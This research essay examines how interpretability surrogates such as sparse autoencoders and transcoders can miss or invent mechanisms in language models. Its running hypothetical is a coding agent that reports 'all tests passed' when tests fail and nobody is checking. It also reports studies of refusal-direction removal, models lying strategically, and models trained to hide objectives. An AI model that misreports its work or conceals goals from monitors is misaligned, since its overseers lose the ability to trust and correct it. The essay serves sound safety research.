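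Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that the linear formula predicts and the remaining, nonlinear part. As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank, as one would expect if it contained features that the smaller dictionaries had no room for. With the average number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers but fell somewhat in other layers. A stronger procedure for choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

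This suggests that larger dictionaries will not remove all of the remainder, although it is less clear what the nonlinear part contains. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one trained on nonlinear error did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. Some of the nonlinear error may also come from the autoencoder and correspond to nothing in the original model. But the nonlinear error does affect the model's predictions, since each part of the error increased the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

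Training on a narrower subject can reduce the linearly predictable part of a dictionary's error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text had smaller errors on such text than general-purpose ones, and that less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. A team investigating the coding agent could train a dictionary on software tasks. The dictionary would gain detail about code but lose coverage of everything else, so the team would need to know in advance which subject the mechanism belongs to.

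A more direct way to find out whether errors matter is to remove them and measure the effect on performance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". The autoencoders' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. Fewer than 100 features and error nodes explained most of the model's performance. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced performance, which stayed low however many features were kept. Removing the errors in the MLP and attention outputs reduced it less.

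*What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a model roughly 30 times larger. In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word of each prompt with their average values. This reduced faithfulness to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the altered model performs as well as the original and 0 means it performs no better than with every part averaged out. When they then restored about 25 features in two later layers to their original values, faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment.

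So the dictionary did contain features for the result of the computation, such as whether the subject is plural, but the steps leading to them appear to have run largely through the error nodes. The researchers favour the explanation that the model builds up such a feature over several layers, and that an autoencoder trained on one layer doesn't capture the half-finished version. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders never learned, or older and cruder versions of the ones they did. Swapping in the errors from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number pushes the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors carry specific information about the sentence. This effect is hard to explain if removing the errors matters only because it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs and makes them malfunction.

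Subject–verb agreement is very common in English text, so rarity can't explain why these steps are missing. A frequent and well-understood behaviour can still depend on the remainder.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten such chains of steps, but error nodes still play a large role in their graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports two scores for its best version. The completeness score, 0.90, is roughly the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's importance. The replacement score, 0.62, is the share of influence along whole paths from the prompt to the output that passes through features alone. Error nodes can therefore account for a tenth of the influence at each step but more than a third over whole paths, because a single error node anywhere on a path excludes that path from the replacement score.

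### Attention patterns copied from the original

Researchers still commonly freeze the original model's attention patterns when studying a single prompt, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The resulting graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why an attention head attended to the source word.

When a mechanism lies in parts that the surrogate copies from the original model, fidelity scores can't show that the surrogate leaves it unexplained, because the copied parts match the original perfectly. In the extreme case, a "surrogate" that replaced nothing would have perfect fidelity without explaining any of the model.

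*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives two examples of what a graph can leave out. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by one that ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The earlier graph for this prompt contained a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, which explains only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. When the same model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer, but did not show how the model identified B as correct.

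Their new method explains the scores from which attention patterns are computed. An attention head compares the activations at two positions, q and k, and computes a score of the form

score = x_q^T W x_k

where W is a matrix of the head's weights. If a sparse autoencoder breaks each activation vector into a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum of terms for pairs of features, along with terms that involve the errors. For the first prompt, important heads matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed those features from the "Sally" position as the heads saw it, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and guessed common aunt names. For the multiple-choice question, the heads were drawn to features that marked an answer as correct.

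The method recovers some of what is lost when attention is frozen. But a single score doesn't determine the attention pattern, because a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues also have no automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending to a position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses no replacement model and instead traces the signals that cause each head to attend to a pair of tokens.

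The important step in the coding agent could well be of this kind. Suppose an attention head searches the instructions for any mention of a reviewer. If there is one, the head passes on information that leads to an honest report. Otherwise, it attends to the first token and passes on nothing useful. With the attention pattern frozen, the graph for a false report would show a head attending to the first token, which looks harmless.

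### Redundant pathways

A network can have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. A surrogate with only one of them can match the original's outputs perfectly, and training for simplicity favours leaving the other out. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that current parameter decomposition methods reward reproducing the output with as few components as possible, so they tend to switch off duplicates.

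Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this with a toy model trained to copy a number from one position to another. During training, they randomly disabled each of its two attention layers 40% of the time, but never both at once, so the model learned the task twice. When they decomposed it, many of the attention components had a duplicate hidden in the undecomposed part. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment, but not in an experiment on two short lines of Python.

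One test for hidden duplicates is to remove a component from the extracted circuit, then remove the same component from the full network. If the circuit's performance drops but the full network's barely changes, something outside the circuit probably performs the same function. The test works only when this backup compensates almost completely, so it applies to a small fraction of components.

Backups are common in ordinary language models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in circuits by the logic they resemble. It finds that OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough, typically join backup paths for the same function. To change the answer in the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the attention heads. When they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting, they had to alter fewer than half as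 many, so they suspect other heads had been compensating.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of a model's output distribution. Agreement on the top token is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate contains the rest of the model's computation.

Redundancy is most dangerous when the two pathways agree on the evaluation data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose one pathway in the coding agent reads the test log and reports what it contains, while a second writes whatever the user would like to hear. When all the tests pass, both produce the report "all tests passed", so a surrogate trained mostly on such cases needs only the first to match the agent. The second is then missing from the surrogate, although it will determine the agent's report when a test fails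 and nobody seems to be checking.

### Mechanisms made of harmless-looking features

A surrogate may also contain every part of a harmful mechanism without a reader recognising it, because features with harmless labels can cause harm in combination.

The features that matter may not be the most active ones. Templeton and colleagues looked at a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Claude 3 Sonnet completed with "Sacramento". The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but it was only the 70th most active across the prompt. The feature for California was 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a list of the most active features can omit steps in the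 model's reasoning.

A mechanism could also depend on exactly how active a feature is. Suppose a feature labelled "code review" has the value 3.2 when the prompt mentions a reviewer and 3.0 when it doesn't, and a later layer responds only to values above 3.1. The list of active features is the same in both cases. If the surrogate rounds both values to 3, the difference disappears, but the average error barely increases. Templeton and colleagues report something similar for weak activations: setting values below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and the strongest ones do have the most effect on behaviour. Still, a mechanism that used weak activations would be missing from the surrogate, and the fidelity score would barely change.

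Some steps in a mechanism consist of a feature staying inactive. If a feature normally leads the agent to mention failed tests, the harmful mechanism might simply suppress that feature when nobody is checking. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so the graph of a false report would have no node for the suppressed one, and researchers would have to know which feature was missing before looking for it.

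A concept without its own feature isn't necessarily missing from the surrogate, because several features can express it together. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The London boroughs without features may be represented in the same way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives some support for this in a synthetic model. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points never recovered certain true features as stable individual directions, but the unstable directions still spanned the same subspace each time. One can also subtract the well-recovered features from an activation and look for the missing ones in what remains.

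The reply is right about information, so the missing boroughs don't show that the reconstruction lost 40% of what Claude knew about London. But it helps much less in a search for dangerous mechanisms, because a team that reads features one at a time will not find a concept that exists only as a combination of features, and there are far too many combinations to read. The surrogate could then reproduce the false reports faithfully even though the search found nothing.

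The team can find out which problem it has if it already suspects a particular concept. It can train one simple classifier to detect signs of a reviewer from the agent's original activations, and another to detect them from the surrogate's reconstruction of those activations. If only the first classifier works, the surrogate has probably lost the information. If both work, the reconstruction still contains the information, and the team still has to find which features carry it and what the agent does with them.

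## Checking in the original network what the surrogate shows

A surrogate can also contain things that the original network lacks. Suppose the investigators find a feature in the coding agent's surrogate labelled "nobody will check this", with an arrow from it to "all tests passed". The label summarises when the surrogate's feature is active, and the arrow describes how the surrogate arrives at its output. The agent itself may have no such mechanism. The investigators have a good reason to test the agent, but they have a finding about it only if those tests come out as predicted.

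### Plausible features in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an interpretability method finds meaningful features in one, the meaning must come from the text or the method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with randomised versions. For some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for others they used the models before training. They trained autoencoders on every version, had another language model describe 100 features from each, and measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which the features were active.

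For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. One explanation the researchers offer is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. An autoencoder could then find a tidy feature for the word "reviewer" in an agent that has learned nothing about reviewers. The feature would correctly describe something in the agent's activations, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent had learned anything.

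One measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds to "nobody will read this", "no need for a review" and "just merge it" is therefore less likely to come from the text alone than one that responds only to "review".

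*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper reports a comparable test on BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences, and did the same with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. At every layer, the classifiers for the trained model did much better than guessing, but a statistical test couldn't distinguish their performance from that of the classifiers for the random copies.

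Other properties passed the test at least in part. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. For the latitude and longitude of place names, the researchers randomised everything in a small Pythia model except the token vectors, to separate what the network computed from what was already in the words. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance.

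To put a number on this, the paper uses

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a modest number is enough for a conventional test.

### A different algorithm with the same outputs

A surrogate may describe a trained network's outputs correctly and its algorithm wrongly. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example. His original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

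|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these pairs. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder developed a feature that was active on that list and output the whole list. The original network processes each number separately and stores no list. The transcoder memorised one because its training rewards having few active features, and memorising the list lets it use one feature instead of three.

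A small change to the input exposes the difference. Suppose the memorised feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list this correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number changes to 0.8, the original returns 0.8, 1, 1, but the feature alone returns 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. Olah penalised the transcoder when its outputs responded to such small changes differently from the original's, and the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the results preliminary and doesn't expect matching the original's responses exactly to be desirable in networks with superposition. Still, the toy example shows how a false alarm could arise. If the data for the coding agent's surrogate contained hundreds of copies of one news story about falsified tests, the surrogate could have a feature for that story that the agent never had.

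*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a surrogate that leaves out a real step. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the activations perfectly on all 16 inputs but never used a second-layer feature. Instead, it learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network stops it from computing the answer, which shows that the network does use the step the transcoder left out.

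The likely cause is that training a cross-layer transcoder adds almost no penalty when an already active feature writes to later layers, but a larger one when another feature activates. The same researchers found signs of this in real models. In their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The imbalance disappeared when they trained transcoders for the same model in which each transcoder feature writes to only one layer. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

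The risk is greater when the surrogate is a different model, as when outside researchers study an open model to learn about a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from four families on classification tasks, deleting parts of the input one at a time to see which parts each model's answer depended on. Overall, pairs of models agreed much more about the answers than about which parts of the input mattered, although the pattern reversed on questions that both models got right. Outsiders can run this test on a closed model, but they can't change its activations, so they can't run the most informative of the checks below.

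### Labels that fit for the wrong reason

Even when the network really has a feature, the feature's label can mislead researchers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. This test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something merely correlated with it. They mention an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures contained a copyright tag.

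For example, the feature labelled "nobody will check this" may instead respond to short prompts, if prompts that mention a reviewer tend to be longer. The investigators can test this by writing long prompts that mention no reviewer and short ones that do. If the feature is active on the long prompts and inactive on the short ones, the label is right about when the feature is active. It could still be wrong about the feature's effect, since the agent might use the same information only to decide how formally to write.

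### Five checks, and what each excludes

The first check is the random-network control, in which the investigators run the same search on copies of the agent with randomised weights. If they find equally convincing features in those copies, they have probably found a property of the prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends milder controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or applying a random rotation to the activations at one layer, which can take no more than one run of the network. A feature can pass all of these controls even if the agent doesn't use it.

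Before changing the feature in the agent, the investigators write down what they expect to happen. They might predict that suppressing it will make the agent admit the three failed tests but leave its description of the code unchanged. The second part of the prediction is as useful as the first, because an intervention that disrupts the agent more broadly would change the description too. Writing the prediction down also stops the investigators from inventing an explanation for whatever they observe, which is easy to do when thousands of features change at once.

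They then carry out the intervention in the agent itself. If the predicted change occurs, the finding isn't merely a quirk of the surrogate. They should also push the agent's activations by the same amount in random directions, to check that the change depends on the direction of the push.

A failed intervention doesn't always refute the finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two parts, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is on if either part is on. When X is on, switching A off doesn't change the output, because B keeps it on, even though A is a real pathway. Switching A on while X is off turns the output on, and the same is true of B. Investigators should therefore activate the feature where it is normally inactive as well as suppress it where it is normally active.

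The investigators then repeat the intervention on prompts they didn't use to find the feature, such as prompts that involve other programming languages or imply in other ways that nobody will read the report. This can reveal that the mechanism matters only on the original prompt, or that the label fitted a coincidence in the first set of examples. It also shows how far the finding extends.

Finally, the investigators run the agent without any intervention on a prompt with three failed tests and no sign of a checker, and see whether it writes "all tests passed". If it does, they know their interventions didn't cause the false report. They have already done this if they began with a transcript of a false report; if they began with the surrogate, they can use the mechanism to work out what sort of prompt to try. The prompt and the successful suppression together form a witness that others can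 retest, and each check has lowered the false-positive rate.

### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

Šekrst and Geld treat an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) as the best available standard for such checks. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

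To find out, the researchers computed an attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They read samples of text on which the important features were active and grouped the features by meaning. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that favour saying "Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut that coexists with this two-step route. These findings described the transcoder, and the researchers settled their labels and groups before testing any of the findings on Claude.

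The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude itself, by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but barely affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Claude named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and gave words that weren't capitals when they suppressed the features for naming a capital.

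For the last test, they needed features representing another US state. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and got a graph of the same shape, with California in place of Texas. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

This prediction is much more demanding than "the answer will change". Many interventions could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of one particular state that the prompt doesn't mention. The suppression experiments show that Texas depends on Dallas, and the swap shows that the answer changes to match whichever state is active. Cross-layer transcoders have a known bias towards skipping middle steps, which makes the one found here more credible. Since the shortcut remains, the experiment doesn't show that Claude relies only on the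 two-step route.

The surrogate, a transcoder, determined which directions in Claude's activations counted as "Texas" and "California", but the original network, Claude itself, produced the word "Sacramento". If the transcoder described Claude badly, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear in Claude.

Some measurements in the experiment are less independent than others, however. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call such agreement trivial and regard the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. One confirmed case is enough to support the claim that Claude contains a Texas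 step, but with this success rate, an uninformative graph is weak evidence that Claude had nothing to find.

### What a successful intervention leaves unexplained

Šekrst and Geld accept the Dallas result but argue that it leaves the problem of surrogates "reduced and not removed", because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder. Claude's own representation of Texas could have different boundaries from the transcoder's, and a successful swap would not reveal this.

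Šekrst and Geld's main target is the natural language autoencoder, a newer surrogate. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and a second copy turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that this rewards descriptions that identify a state, whether or not they explain what it does. For example, a description might read "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to recover the activation, the second half can be false without lowering the score. Intervening on the activation could expose the false half, because different accounts of what the state does imply different changes in behaviour.

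But even an intervention may not show what kind of state it changed. In one experiment with these autoencoders, the developers took a description of a model's activation that mentioned even numbers being rewarded and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They converted this edit into a direction in the model's activations and steered the model along it, which changed the model's choices. They saw this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a record of the task's instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since either would respond to the steering in the same way.

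The same doubt applies to the coding agent. If suppressing a feature makes the agent's reports honest, the feature helps cause the false reports, but it could represent the absence of a checker, a hurried user, or a project that doesn't matter much. Investigators can narrow these possibilities by testing other prompts. For example, a feature that represents low stakes should be inactive when the agent works unsupervised on software for a hospital. The finding that the agent has a mechanism for false reports still holds, but the doubt limits what investigators can call the mechanism and how confidently they can predict where else it will operate.

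Šekrst and Geld add that this kind of checking takes a lot of human effort for every prompt. They also observe that researchers can check a claim about a hidden objective against a known answer when the objective was planted, but not in a production model.

### When the intervention creates the mechanism

An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which changing activations along a chosen direction produced the expected result by activating a pathway the network wasn't using.

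Suppose the agent's activation at some point is a pair of numbers (u, v). On ordinary prompts, u is 1 when there is no sign of a checker and 0 when there is one, while v is always 0. Later layers don't use u, but the agent writes a false report whenever v is above 0.5. Suppose also that the surrogate has a feature whose value is u + v and whose direction is (1, 1). On ordinary prompts this feature is active exactly when there is no sign of a checker, so its label is accurate. The investigators take a prompt that mentions a checker, where the activation is (0, 0), and add the feature. The activation becomes (1, 1) and the agent falsifies its report, as they predicted. But in the unaltered agent, the absence of a checker doesn't cause a false report, because it changes only u.

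Running the unaltered agent on a prompt without a checker reveals the mistake, because its activation there is (1, 0) and it reports honestly. The investigators could also have copied this activation into the run with the checker, instead of adding a direction that the surrogate supplied, and the report would again have been honest. An activation recorded on a real prompt is one the agent reaches, whereas zeros, averages and large artificial pushes may produce activations it never reaches.

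Some unnatural interventions are still useful. In the example with two copies of X, A is never on while B is off unless researchers force it, and forcing it is how they discover both pathways. The size and place of an intervention help to show whether it is useful. Stronger interventions are weaker evidence of how the model normally works. In some of their swaps, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the replacement features more strongly when these didn't represent a US state, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

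In their study of rhyming poems, Claude wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", and features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line began. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did so at that line break. If the intervention had simply forced a word into the output, one would expect it to work at other positions too.

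In the example with u and v, the investigators were wrong about what triggers the false reports, but they did find that parts of the agent turn a high v into a false report. Some unusual prompt might raise v, and if they find such a prompt, they have a witness. Until then, they have shown only that the agent can produce false reports when somebody alters it from inside. This is weak evidence of a harmful tendency, because a strong enough alteration can make a language model write many things that it would never write by itself.

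### Three explanations of one small network

Networks trained on group operations, which researchers had to explain three times, show how much an explanation can get wrong and still pass tests in the original network. The main example is the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that is equivalent to doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can run it on all of them.

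According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and translates the product back into a rearrangement. The paper gives four lines of evidence for this. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues then studied the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found that nearly every neuron sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 in the first place. Each neuron helps establish whether the answer belongs to a given set, and 25 such sets are enough to identify any rearrangement.

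Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening in 128 trained networks. The account implied that the network encodes its two inputs differently, and swapping the encodings cut accuracy from almost 100% to 1%. It also implied that a neuron's two input signals must cancel at the right moments. Reversing the sign of one signal reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value reduced the networks' already very small error, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. They concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the network.

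In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but passing them was therefore only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which an explanation has to yield a proof of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated how far the real network's outputs could differ from it. Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other on some input. If the difference between the networks can change that margin by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer, but there is no such guarantee if the margin could change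 by 7. For the coset explanation, this procedure could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any of 100 trained networks. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor result is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

Their own explanation combines the matrices with the cosets. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and in many of these they found specific ways the network departed from their explanation. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the matrices a network uses still vary with its random starting point, and researchers discover which ones only after training.

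The first two teams saw real patterns in individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined. The mistake was to treat them as a full account of how the network computes its answer. If the investigators confirm a mechanism for false reports in the coding agent, a better theory of the agent may change how they describe the mechanism and show what else it is connected to, but the same prompt and intervention will still give the same result. A claim that this mechanism alone determines what the agent reports would be much less secure.

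## How often a search misses a mechanism known to be present

Researchers have to measure a search's sensitivity on models that they know have the mechanism, because they don't know whether the coding agent has it. Sometimes other methods have shown that an ordinary model represents a concept or behaves in a certain way. Otherwise, researchers can train a behaviour into a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it.

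### Refusal and harmful intent

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. Without using a surrogate, researchers can find a direction in the activations that refusal depends on. They average the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtract the average for harmless ones. If they remove this direction from the activations, the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. A good surrogate should contain something that corresponds to the refusal direction.

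*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) tests this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders with identical settings, one on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the Pile autoencoder recovered 95% of the loss and the chat autoencoder 96%. But a single feature from the chat autoencoder reconstructed the refusal direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile autoencoder did.

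Someone reading the Pile autoencoder's features could easily have missed refusal. Of the three features that differed most between harmful and harmless requests, one was often active at the end of the assistant's responses, and another was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated feature for them. They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so this example can't show how often such misses happen.

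Chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common. A sensitivity measured with one autoencoder may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

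In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger test of whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on prompts from other datasets. Some of these used new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and some only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous instruction.

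Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes on the model's raw activations scored 1.0 on fresh prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the new kinds. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probes on the new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

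Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes trained on the raw activations, this lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The probe still scored about 0.95, so most of the information about harmful intent survived, but some was in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed this loss.

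Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the features did worse. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder did help them find and fix a flaw in their training data, because a feature for question marks led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without autoencoders could uncover such flaws about as well. They add in a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, that autoencoder probes didn't consistently beat simpler ones even in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness.

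Results were similar when the concept was whether a question can be answered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that probes on raw activations beat autoencoder features on familiar kinds of question, and that the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. A team searching the coding agent for a mechanism nobody has observed would have no such examples, so it couldn't train a probe, and its search of the autoencoder's features would probably be less sensitive than these results suggest.

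### Deception features during strategic lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied lies that more closely resemble the agent's false reports. They adapted a party game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. They gave each model an invented record of the earlier rounds, told it that it was the secret leader of one side, and had it answer players who asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

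The researchers then examined automatically labelled features from public autoencoders for Gemma models. Four features, labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying, although suppressing a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas.

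A team that monitored those four features would have missed most of the lies. The secrecy feature would have caught them, but it might also raise false alarms during honest play, because a player with a secret role has something to hide even when it isn't lying. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies may be more like acting than like a false report to an employer.

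The failure may lie in the labels rather than the autoencoders. In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. This time they ignored the labels and found that all the feature activations, taken together, separated the prompts where the model made the trade from those where it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". This fits the earlier point that harmful behaviour can depend on features with harmless labels. But the experiment compared trading with refusing, not lying with honesty, and some of these features may only reflect the wording of the prompts.

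### Auditing games

An auditing game tests a whole search instead of a single feature. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and others ran such a game with a model they had trained to seek high scores from its reward model (the program that rates its answers during training) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it.

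*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques in that game, so the overall result can't show how many teams would have succeeded without an autoencoder, or with only an autoencoder. There were also only four attempts, all on the same model. Three succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate.

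Automated auditors make much larger tests possible. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, similar to the coding agent's, is hard-coding the answers to test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

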